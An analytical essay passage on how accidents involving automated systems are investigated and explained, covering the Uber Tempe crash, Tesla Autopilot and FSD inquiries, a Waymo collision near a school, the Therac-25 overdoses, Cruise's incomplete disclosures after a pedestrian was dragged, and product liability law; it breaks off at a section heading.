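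Uber's later changes are further evidence that an alternative was feasible. By December 2018, it had moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on. It had also changed the software to keep an object's movement history after reclassifying it, allow for jaywalkers, and brake to soften a crash. It gradually removed the one-second suppression and reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time.

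Hindsight can distort this comparison too. Appicharla (2026), in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, warns of *outcome bias*, the tendency to judge a decision by its result rather than by what people knew at the time. That warning is a fair objection to some criticisms of the braking limits, since false alarms can also cause crashes. It is much less convincing for jaywalking, because Uber had already included jaywalking in its operators' training.

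### The operator and the company

The NTSB also asked what a careful driver would have done. Such a driver might not have noticed the woman while the car was coming out of a curve, but would have had a clear view of her from 3.9 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator had two to four seconds to see her and start responding, which was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Video from the car makes the road look much darker than it looked to investigators when they returned at the same time of night.

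Uber's operator was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the vehicle was moving, and looked up again only about one second before the impact.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

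This order is open to question because Uber's design depended on the operator noticing dangers without any alert from the car. The research that the NTSB reviewed shows that people are very bad at watching for rare failures, and that they get worse as the machine improves. Five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew from two operators to one. It had cameras facing the operators, so it could have found out that its assumption about them was unreliable, but supervisors said they rarely looked at the recordings.

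On the other hand, streaming a video is a more deliberate lapse than letting one's attention drift. The NTSB does not assign blame, so its findings are compatible with both points. But its statement of probable cause leaves out most of what it found wrong with the design.

### The first inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot is a driver assistance system that controls a car's speed and keeps it in its lane, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot was going 74 miles per hour when it hit a truck's trailer that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida. Neither the car nor its driver, Joshua Brown, had braked. The impact tore off the car's roof and killed Brown.

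Tesla itself has made a version of the claim about a different crash, in China. According to testimony submitted to the Oregon Legislature, the company said it had "no reason to believe" that Autopilot had ever functioned "other than as designed".

NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Tesla's systems might "not function as designed". When it closed the inquiry in January 2017, NHTSA (2017) reported that it had found no defects, "nor any incidents in which the systems did not perform as designed". It added that closing the inquiry was not a finding that no defect existed.

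NHTSA looked beyond malfunction and compared Tesla's automatic emergency braking with that of other manufacturers. None of the dozen manufacturers it asked had designed their systems to brake for crossing vehicles. In NHTSA's own tests, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to a crossing target. Earlier research had found that such braking was unreliable and might increase false alarms. This is reasonable evidence that no better emergency braking was available at the time.

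It is weaker evidence about Autopilot as a whole, because Tesla could also have limited where drivers used the system. The company said it had designed the steering function for highways with a central divider and clear lane markings, and its manual restricted use to highways and limited-access roads. But the software worked on any road, and NHTSA accepted that drivers were responsible for choosing a suitable one. According to NHTSA, the timing of Autopilot's warnings already depended partly on the class of road, so the car had some information that Tesla could have used to restrict where Autopilot worked.

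NHTSA also considered misuse, because American courts have held that a risk from foreseeable misuse can count as a safety defect. It found that the truck should have been visible for at least seven seconds, and called distractions that long "uncommon, but foreseeable". Tesla's engineers had considered that drivers might stop paying attention or fall asleep, and had added warnings for drivers who kept their hands off the wheel. NHTSA concluded that these measures appeared to address the unreasonable risk. Mobileye, which supplied Tesla's camera system, said it had warned Tesla not to let drivers take their hands off the wheel. According to Associated Press' *US ends probe of Tesla fatal crash without seeking recall* (2017), NHTSA evaluated this claim, which Tesla disputed, and still found no defect.

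### What the NTSB made of the same crash

NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) agreed that the car had not malfunctioned. It concluded that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck". It attributed the crash mainly to the truck driver's failure to give way and to Brown's inattention, which came from relying too much on Autopilot.

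But it named Autopilot's operational design as a contributing factor, because the design let Brown disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. Good Morning America quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as saying the system gave the driver "far too much leeway" to divert his attention.

NHTSA had treated the manual's restrictions as instructions to the driver, but the NTSB asked why a system built for certain roads would run on others. The NTSB reached a similar conclusion about a 2019 crash in Delray Beach, Florida, where another Tesla went under a crossing trailer and its driver died. This time, it explicitly cited Tesla's failure to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for.

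### How NHTSA changed its conclusion

NHTSA investigated Autopilot again after several Teslas hit emergency vehicles at the scenes of earlier crashes. The inquiry came to cover the methods Tesla used to monitor drivers and keep them engaged (NHTSA, 2024). By the end, NHTSA's stated concern was that Autopilot's controls might be "insufficient to prevent crashes due to lack of driver engagement", a problem that a system can have even when it works exactly as designed.

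The agency reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside about half, for instance because another driver was at fault or the data were insufficient. In its closing summary, NHTSA (2024) sorted the remaining 467 into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path although an attentive driver would have had time to respond.
- In 145, the car lost grip and left the road, usually in the wet.
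- In 111, the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident, and the car left the road.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes where investigators could estimate this. Where they could establish the driver's response, 82% of drivers had braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. Yet the drivers had met Tesla's criteria for staying engaged. The monitoring system had apparently worked as specified while failing to keep drivers attentive.

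NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined weak monitoring with a system that did much of the driving, which led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which misuse apparently played a part. In December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla had recalled about two million cars to improve their warnings.

| | NHTSA, 2017 | NTSB, 2017 | NHTSA, 2024 |
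|---|---|---|---|
| Did it blame a malfunction? | No | No | No |
| Compared with other manufacturers | Emergency braking was typical | Emergency braking was typical | The mix of weak monitoring and extensive control was unusual |
| Foreseeable misuse | Tesla appeared to have addressed it | The design permitted it | Tesla's safeguards were insufficient |
| Result | No defect identified | The design contributed to the crash | Inquiry closed after a recall |

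The standard for foreseeable misuse changed the most. In 2017 NHTSA was satisfied that Tesla had considered inattentive drivers and warned them, but by 2024 it was checking whether the warnings worked. NHTSA's 2017 report had already stated that manufacturers must "design with the inattentive driver in mind".

Investigators also came to draw a different conclusion from the comparison with a careful driver. In 2017, the seven seconds in which Brown could have seen the truck were mainly evidence that he was distracted. In 2024, similar delays across dozens of crashes were evidence that the system let drivers become distracted. An unusually careless driver might explain one crash, but it is harder to explain a pattern across many drivers by individual carelessness.

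The later evidence is also limited, because NHTSA examined crashes and so missed the trips on which Autopilot drivers noticed a hazard and braked. Distracted people also hit visible obstacles in ordinary cars. The 59 crashes therefore do not show how often Autopilot drivers look away, or whether they crash more than other drivers. NHTSA relied partly on comparing designs to fill this gap. For example, when a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, while the other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. NHTSA thought Tesla's approach could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

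### Tesla inquiries in late 2026

When NHTSA closed the Autopilot inquiry, it opened another to find out whether the recall had worked. In October 2025 it began investigating 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable system that can also change lanes and make turns but still requires supervision. The investigation followed 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injured people, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026).

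A separate NHTSA inquiry concerns poor visibility. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that the agency upgraded this inquiry in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage, covering about 3.2 million cars. The upgrade followed nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA is examining whether FSD recognises when glare or dust is impairing its cameras and whether it warns drivers properly. If Tesla never designed the software to detect some kinds of glare, it could truthfully say that the software worked as designed, and NHTSA would still have to decide whether the software should have detected them.

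Misuse has also continued. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD switched on, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active. Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật, mặc xe tự lái* describes an NBC News investigation that found dozens of videos of Tesla drivers who appeared to be asleep, including 17 posted in 2026. Some owners had defeated the monitoring by covering the cabin camera with a folded banknote. The videos don't show how common this misuse is, but Tesla can hardly call it unforeseeable now.

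Investigators also need to interpret evidence of a driver override carefully. In *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, Campbell (2026) reports one such case, which NHTSA is also investigating. An override can be a driver's deliberate choice, in which case the system may have had little to do with the crash. But the 111 accidental overrides in the Autopilot inquiry show that a design can also make it easy for drivers to take control without realising it.

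### Waymo near a school in Santa Monica

Waymo's robotaxis have no one supervising them from behind the wheel, so the company cannot blame a crash on a distracted driver. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, one of the robotaxis hit a student near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the police statement in Fox News (2026), the student had entered the road outside the crosswalk, away from the crossing guard, and was not injured.

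Waymo said that the student suddenly came out from behind a tall SUV, and that its car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. In Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the student at about 14. If those figures are right, the car braked much better than a careful person would have. Impact energy is proportional to the square of speed, so an impact at 6 miles per hour has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14.

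However, the comparison covers only what happened after the student appeared. It leaves out whether a careful driver would have been going 17 miles per hour past a tall SUV parked outside a school at the start of the school day. A driver who could not see behind the SUV and knew that children were nearby might have slowed down in advance, even though that speed may be sensible on many streets.

A slightly lower starting speed could have prevented the collision. The same braking over the same distance reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount. By Waymo's figures, the car slowed from about 17 miles per hour to about 6, a reduction of about 17² − 6² = 253. Starting at 16 miles per hour, whose square is 256, it would have slowed to less than 2. Starting at 15, it would have stopped before reaching the student. Waymo's figures are approximate, so the exact threshold is uncertain,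 but the choice of speed deserves as much attention as the braking.

The specification determines both how hard the car brakes when a person appears and how fast it drives where a person might appear. Waymo's statement is evidence that the braking worked well. To judge the speed, investigators would need to know how fast careful drivers go on that street on a school morning, and what Waymo's software does when a parked vehicle blocks its view near a school. Waymo said it had contacted NHTSA the same day, and that NHTSA intended to investigate.

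A legal limit sometimes makes the question simpler, because investigators can compare the car's speed with it. AutoSpies' *NHTSA Opens Probe For Tesla Robotaxis Speeding And Ignoring School Zones* reports that in October 2026 NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the posted limits near schools. But a car that obeys the limit may still be going too fast for the circumstances.

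### Can a low crash rate settle the matter?

Waymo can reply that one collision is weak evidence about a whole fleet, and that its cars crash much less often than people do. There is good independent evidence for the lower crash rate. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The paper found that driverless Waymo cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

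The crash figures were hard to compare mainly because companies have to report even minor incidents with automated cars to the federal government, while people often don't call the police about a scrape. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of the automated cars' crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of them. They then compared the rate for driverless Waymo cars with the rate of crashes in state police records.

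Their result depends on those judgements, but moderate errors would not reverse it. Suppose human drivers have 100 reportable crashes over some distance and Waymo has 32. If the researchers had overlooked a third of Waymo's reportable crashes, the true number would be 48, still less than half the human figure. The rates would be equal only if they had missed about two in three. There could also be errors in the other direction, because people sometimes fail to report crashes they should. Waymo's mileage came partly from the company, and its cars may use different streets or drive at different times of day from other traffic.

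The result also applies only to the driverless cars in the study, not to Tesla's systems. Because it covers crashes of very different severity, it cannot by itself show how the risk of death compares. Measuring that would take far more miles.

Earlier claims about Tesla's safety show how much such findings depend on the data. In 2017 NHTSA reported that the rate of crashes with airbag deployments had fallen by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autopilot's steering function. The figure covered all driving before and after the installation, whether or not drivers were using the function. Researchers later obtained the data through a lawsuit, and *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim* concluded that the result was "not well-founded", citing problems in the mileage figures.

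By 2024 NHTSA was warning that Tesla did not learn of every Autopilot crash. The company mostly received data when an airbag or similar device deployed, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of police-reported crashes. Senator Markey's office added in a 2026 letter that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends the data, leaving some of the worst crashes uncounted.

An accurate average crash rate can still hide a specification error. In a hypothetical example, human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, and in four of them a child steps out from behind a parked vehicle. An automated fleet has 32 crashes over the same distance, but eight are of this kind. The fleet's overall crash rate is 68% lower, even though it has twice as many of these crashes. If a lower speed near schools would prevent most of them, the builder should make that change despite the better overall rate.

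The low rate still matters, because taking the whole fleet off the road while engineers fixed the error could cause more crashes than it prevented if people drove themselves instead. A regulator might therefore require a software update or restrict the cars near schools, and let them continue elsewhere.

Uber's record before Tempe shows that a count of past crashes may reveal little about a particular danger. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car, and in two more, pedestrians vandalized it. Those figures might have been a reason to worry about other drivers, but they didn't show how the software would respond to a woman pushing a bicycle across the road.

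## How do builders' accounts shape the reading of an accident?

Most of the figures for the collision near the school in Santa Monica came from Waymo, including the estimate of how an attentive human would have driven. This is normal, since a builder usually knows more about an accident than anyone else. But the builder also has the most to lose from some of the possible explanations.

Builders influence how an accident is understood partly because it may take their own software and engineers to interpret the logs and find out why, for example, a car stopped where it did. The builder also tends to speak first, since reporters want an explanation within hours and official investigators may need a year or more. Boeing's chief executive, for example, defended the 737 MAX's certification long before any final report came out.

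The builder can also choose the comparison, as Waymo did when it compared its car's braking with a human's but left out approach speed. It can present the same event as a machine's failure, an operator's inattention or a badly set up test. AI companies can use the last of these explanations when they report incidents with their own systems. A builder can do all this without saying anything false, but sometimes its statements are false too.

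### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) made the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) counts six known overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal. According to the Online Ethics Center's *Therac-25 Case Narrative*, hospitals heard that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that it was "virtually impossible" to overdose a patient.

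In September 1985, after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL modified the Therac-25 at a hospital in Yakima, Washington. The company wrote that the changes had improved the hazard rate by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. That December, a woman treated at Yakima developed red stripes on her hip. The staff suspected the slotted trays that shaped the beam, but had already thrown them away. They also X-rayed her heating pad and found that its wires did not match the stripes.

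The hospital asked AECL about the damage, and AECL replied in February 1986 that it "could not have been produced by any malfunction of the Therac-25" or by operator error. AECL gave two pages of technical reasons and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries elsewhere, although it had modified this machine because of one such injury. The staff settled on "cause unknown". Their physicist later explained that they had not believed the machine could be at fault after a safety improvement of five orders of magnitude. But AECL could have calculated such a figure only for hazards it had already thought of.

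The next overdose happened on 21 March 1986 at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. The operator typed "x" for X-rays when she wanted "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. The machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that it had given too small a dose. The machine often paused for trivial reasons, so she pressed the key to continue. Leveson and Turner report that the patient was later estimated to have received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) instead of 180. He died five months after the overdose.

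Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day but could not reproduce the message. One reportedly said that a Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, recalled AECL staff telling him that they knew of no overdoses. They suggested that an electric shock was the cause, but an independent firm found no sign that the machine could give one. The hospital began using the machine again on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made and corrected the same typing mistake, and the patient she was treating died within three weeks.

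### How a hospital found the fault

Hager took the machine out of service and worked through the operator's keystrokes with her until they could reproduce Malfunction 54. It appeared when she edited the prescription quickly, as an experienced operator would. The software could finish reading the prescription before she had finished correcting it. The machine then used beam settings for one kind of treatment while its moving parts were in position for another, and nothing in the software checked that they matched. An AECL engineer could not reproduce the fault until Hager told him to type faster. AECL then measured a dose of 25,000 rads.

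A physicist in Chicago later found the same error in an older model, the Therac-20. For years, new students there had triggered it by typing in unusual ways, which blew fuses. The error had only been a nuisance because the Therac-20 had separate hardware circuits that kept the beam off.

This was a malfunction, since nobody had specified a beam that did not match the rest of the machine. AECL's assurances were therefore wrong even if they meant only that the machine "behaved as designed". Its engineers may have believed them, because they had tried and failed to make the machine malfunction. But failing to reproduce a fault is weak evidence that it doesn't exist when nobody knows which conditions trigger it.

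The assurances delayed the diagnosis by discouraging the Yakima staff from suspecting the machine and by keeping each hospital from learning that others had seen similar injuries. A physicist who sees one strange burn may reasonably suspect a heating pad or an electric shock, but three burns from the same model of machine are much harder to explain that way. Whether candour would have saved the second patient in Tyler is less certain. Hager's own calibration checks had also come out normal, and knowing about Hamilton would not have led him to test the machine by typing faster. But it would have given him a good reason to keep the machine switched off. Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, notes that nobody ever officially investigated the accidents, so the record of what AECL knew is incomplete.

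### What the Cruise car did

On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a Nissan hit a woman crossing the street against the signal and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Nissan's driver fled. Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review how Cruise had dealt with regulators afterwards, and Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the car's behaviour. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with a California regulator.

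Exponent reconstructed these steps:

1. The woman landed in the car's lane about 0.8 seconds before it reached her. The car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour.
2. Its laser sensors could see only her raised leg. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one.
3. After a frontal impact the car would have made an emergency stop. After a side impact its instructions were to pull over, so it stopped for less than a tenth of a second and then moved off with the woman underneath.
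4. It was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but an error in its map kept it from recognising this.
5. It dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 miles per hour, until the software noticed that one wheel was turning differently from the others and stopped the car.

Exponent found no evidence of reported hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the accident. It thought that a human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but that an attentive one would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. Comparison with a careful driver therefore favours the car before the impact but counts heavily against it afterwards, which gave Cruise a reason to talk about what happened before the impact.

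The company's preparations for a meeting with NHTSA the next morning included the line "We have not identified a fault in AV response" (AV stands for autonomous vehicle). Matthew Wood, its director of systems integrity, planned to explain, if asked, that pulling over was the "design response" to a minor collision. This was true in the sense that the car followed its rule for side impacts, but it applied that rule when a woman was lying under its front end. Five weeks later, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and conceded that pulling over was not always the desired response to a collision. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) describes the recall as a remedy for "safety defects".

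### What Cruise told people

The first news reports and the fire department's press release blamed Cruise's car and left out the Nissan. Within minutes, Cruise had a short video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman first, and its executives concentrated on correcting the story.

Just after midnight, Cruise staff wrote for reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". They did not yet know this was false. At 3:45 a.m. Wood told colleagues that the car had apparently moved on with the woman beneath it. More than 100 employees joined a 6 a.m. meeting where this was discussed, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45. They decided not to change the public statement. One participant recalled the argument that Cruise would lose credibility by editing it. Staff kept giving reporters the sentence about the complete stop into the afternoon,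 and CNBC and ABC News published versions of it.

What people learned on 3 October depended on who they were:

| Audience | What Cruise provided | Did they learn about the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | A video that ended before the dragging, and the "complete stop" statement | No |
| NHTSA, in the morning | A spoken summary, and a video that cut out | No |
| NHTSA, in the afternoon | The full video, then a written report that omitted the dragging | Only from the video |
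| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | A spoken summary, and a video that was probably the full one | No, according to the DMV |
| City police, fire and transport officials | The full video and a discussion of the dragging, according to employees | Yes |

Employees said they let the video speak for itself with regulators, playing it and waiting for questions. But poor internet connections interrupted it, and some viewers were apparently too shocked by the first impact to watch the rest. Regulators who didn't know what happened in the parts they missed could not ask about it.

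That afternoon, safety engineers also asked whether to take the cars off the road until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and his chief operating officer decided that the cars' overall record did not justify this, and Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case". The accident was unusual, but the other cars ran the same software, so its rarity was only a partial answer to the engineers' question.

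The dragging became public on 6 October, when Forbes reported it based on a local politician's account. Cruise kept the "complete stop" sentence in its notes for reporters until a week later.

### Did Cruise mean to mislead?

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that the evidence established an intention to mislead them. It gave weight to NHTSA having received the full video within hours. Some evidence did suggest such an intention. In the notes from the preparatory meeting, a company lawyer called the car's movement the "biggest issue", yet nobody raised it with NHTSA. Some employees later recalled, mostly at second hand, that a colleague was relieved the DMV had not noticed.

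The review was unusually frank for one that a company had paid for, and it published many embarrassing messages, but the arrangement also limited it. The firm interviewed no regulators and left the question of the cars' safety to others. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that General Motors was also a client, and that the report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but contained nothing about General Motors' own. SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024) reports that state regulators rejected calls for an independent investigation.

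Cruise accepted Quinn Emanuel's conclusions and reported that nine people, including senior managers, had left because of its response, and that its chief executive had gone as well. The official penalties were as follows:

| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspension of driverless permits, for both the car's behaviour and the omission |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
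| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million, and two years of extra reporting |
| Federal prosecutors | November 2024 | $500,000, under an agreement to defer prosecution for three years |

California fined Cruise the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). NHTSA's *Consent Order* concerns two written reports that left out the dragging, although the form asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report. Two lawyers and a communications director received the draft for approval, and at least one of the lawyers knew about the dragging.

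The criminal case is harder to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion. In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office states that the company accepted responsibility for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. Although companies sometimes accept such charges to avoid a trial, and Quinn Emanuel was writing mainly about the meetings, the firm's more charitable finding should not be taken as final.

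### Builders inside the investigation

An official investigation reduces the builder's influence but doesn't remove it. Under its *party system*, the NTSB invites organisations whose products, staff or activities were involved in an accident to help gather the facts, provided they can supply technical experts. After a plane crash, the parties might include the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union. They can propose findings, but the NTSB's own staff write the analysis and its board members decide the probable cause. Lawyers and insurers cannot represent a party, and parties must not release information about the investigation without permission.

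*Safety in the Skies* (1999), a RAND Corporation study for the NTSB, criticised this system because the parties are often also defendants in lawsuits over the same accident. Their experts have knowledge the NTSB needs but also have a reason to steer the investigation away from certain explanations. RAND wanted to keep the system but recommended that the NTSB rely less on the parties by also drawing on independent experts, such as those at universities and government laboratories.

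Investigators have good reasons to keep manufacturers involved. The NTSB is small, and its staff would need a long time to learn every aircraft or driving system as well as the people who built it. A manufacturer that takes part can also correct a dangerous fault before the final report. Parties with opposing interests can check each other too, since an airline has a strong reason to question a manufacturer that blames the airline's pilots. This check is weaker when a carmaker is the only party with technical knowledge and the driver is dead.

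Tesla's removal from a 2018 crash investigation shows why parties to an investigation are barred from releasing information. On 23 March that year, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver, Walter Huang. Tesla, a party to the investigation, published its own account. TRT World quotes the company's statement that Huang's hands were "not detected on the wheel for six seconds prior to the collision". In April the NTSB removed Tesla as a party for releasing information before investigators had checked it. Tesla said it had chosen to leave so that it would be free to inform the public.

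Tesla's six-second figure was accurate, but the NTSB's preliminary report in June added that the car had detected Huang's hands on the wheel for 34 of the last 60 seconds. Tesla had also mentioned warnings to the driver earlier in the trip, but the NTSB found that the last one came more than 15 minutes before the crash. In the final three seconds, the car sped up from 62 to nearly 71 miles per hour without braking. The fuller account shows a driver who was inattentive at the end, in a car that was accelerating towards a barrier, whereas readers of Tesla's account would have pictured a driver who had ignored the car's warnings right up to the crash.

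In 2020 the NTSB concluded that Autopilot had steered the car off course because of the system's limitations, and that Huang had failed to react, probably because a game on his phone had distracted him. Tesla was right that he had not been paying attention, but its early account gave people little reason to ask what the car had been doing.

### Confidential crash descriptions

NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance, and it publishes the data. But a company can ask NHTSA to withhold some entries, including the description of the crash, from the public as confidential business information, though NHTSA still receives them.

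Tesla was still using this option to withhold crash details in 2026. On 22 August a Tesla crossed the median of a highway in Vineland, New Jersey, and killed the driver of an oncoming car. UA.News' *Tesla confirms driver-assistance system was active 30 seconds before fatal crash*, which relays reporting by the news site Electrek, says Tesla confirmed that its driver assistance had been on within 30 seconds of the crash. Tesla withheld the description of the crash, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area.

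Without these entries, outsiders can hardly apply any of the criteria for automated driving. They cannot tell whether the system or the driver was steering when the car left the road, or whether other crashes involved the same software. The secrecy could even hurt Tesla if the missing description would clear its system.

Companies can argue that competitors would learn from such details. That argument is plausible for a software version or a technical account of how a sensor failed, but much less so for a plain statement that a car crossed a median. NHTSA could publish descriptions of the events and withhold the engineering details.

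How much a builder's silence about a crash counts against its system depends on which accounts the builder usually publishes. Suppose, in an invented example, that the logs clear the system in 50 of 100 crashes, and the company publishes descriptions of 45 of those 50 but only 5 of the other 50. The system was at fault in 45 of the 50 crashes left undescribed, so this company's silence about a crash is strong evidence that the system was at fault. If a company routinely withholds every description, its silence about one crash is not evidence either way.

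### The moral crumple zone

When a builder's account draws attention away from the machine, the blame often falls on whoever was nearest. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure and protect the technology's reputation, even if the operator had little control over the technology. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both cases, people remembered the operators' mistakes much better than the confusing information the machines had given the operators.

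The operator in Tyler could easily have been blamed for the accident. She had mistyped the prescription and then told the machine to continue after an error message. But the display had shown an underdose, and she had learned from many harmless pauses that continuing was the normal response. In Britain, many post office managers were convicted because of shortfalls shown by the Post Office's Horizon accounting software.

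Under Elish's idea, the nearest human can still be at fault. After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged Uber's operator and not the company, but she had been streaming a video when she was supposed to be watching the road. Showing that someone served as a crumple zone requires evidence that people blamed them more than their control over the event warranted. Elish's cases make this plausible for particular accidents, but they can't show how common it is.

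### Experiments on blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to judge invented cases in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine shared the car and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

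In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado (2021) found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers who made mistakes in similar situations, including situations that people might have considered harder for a machine. This finding is compatible with the earlier experiment, though the two seem to conflict, because the comparisons were different. In the earlier experiment, the machine shared a car with a human who had also made a mistake, while in the later one, the human was in a different car. Together, the results suggest that people judge machines harshly unless a human is nearby to share the blame.

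Both experiments used short written stories about invented crashes. Jurors hear evidence for days and argue with each other, so they may judge differently.

Neither experiment tested the phrase "as designed". The participants also knew who had made a mistake, which people usually argue about after a real accident. A direct test would give the same crash report to two randomly chosen groups, add the builder's statement for one of them, and ask both whether the builder should change the system. Without a test like that, it is reasonable to suspect that the phrase shifts blame away from builders, but nobody can say by how much. It might even increase the blame, because some readers could conclude that a builder who designed a car to act as it did is more at fault than one whose car broke.

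### Why people still need the builder's account

Ignoring builders would also lead to mistakes. Cruise was right that the Nissan had hit the woman first, and for several hours it was one of the few organisations trying to correct the news. Exponent could not have explained the false side impact without Cruise's data. Operators do make mistakes, so a builder that blames an operator may be telling the truth.

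Releasing facts early can also protect people. If AECL had told every hospital about the Hamilton overdose as soon as it knew, hospital physicists could have watched for similar burns. A rule that builders must stay silent until an investigation ends would also prevent such warnings. The NTSB's approach is better because a party can still release facts once investigators agree.

Readers can judge a builder's account better if they separate what the builder recorded from what it concluded. Tesla's six-second figure was a measurement that investigators could check, but the suggestion that Huang was the main problem was an interpretation. Builders can make this easier by releasing the whole sequence of events, including the parts that look bad. From the early morning of 3 October, Cruise could have corrected the false headlines and disclosed the dragging in the same statement, since the disclosure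 took only one sentence when Cruise finally made it to NHTSA in writing a month later.

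## What does the claim prove in law?

When an injured person sues a builder, the value of "it behaved as designed" depends on what kind of defect they allege. American law recognises three kinds. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reprints the usual list from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a 1998 summary of the law by the American Law Institute that many state courts consult:

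- A product has a *manufacturing defect* if it "departs from its intended design", even if the maker took every possible care.
- It has a *design defect* if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk of harm, and omitting that alternative left the product not reasonably safe.
- It has a *warning defect* if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced such a risk, and omitting them had the same result.

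Proof that a product behaved as designed defeats a claim of manufacturing defect. It also helps someone who alleges a design defect, because it shows that the harmful behaviour came from the design and not from a broken part. That person still has to prove that the design was defective and caused the injury.

In the earlier shop door example, if the factory fitted one door with a cracked belt, that door has a manufacturing defect. If every door closes on people who stand still for four seconds, the injured man needs to show a design defect, perhaps by pointing to an affordable sensor that detects people who aren't moving.

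The case of the programmer who typed 0.3 seconds instead of 3 is harder to classify. The door departs from its intended design, but so does every other door running the same code. Florida courts limit manufacturing defects to faults in the particular item, so they would probably treat this as a design defect. California's standard jury instructions also include products that differ from their maker's specifications, so it might be a manufacturing defect there. The label matters because someone who proves a manufacturing defect doesn't need to propose a better design, since the product is compared with the builder's own intended design.

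### One crash, three tests

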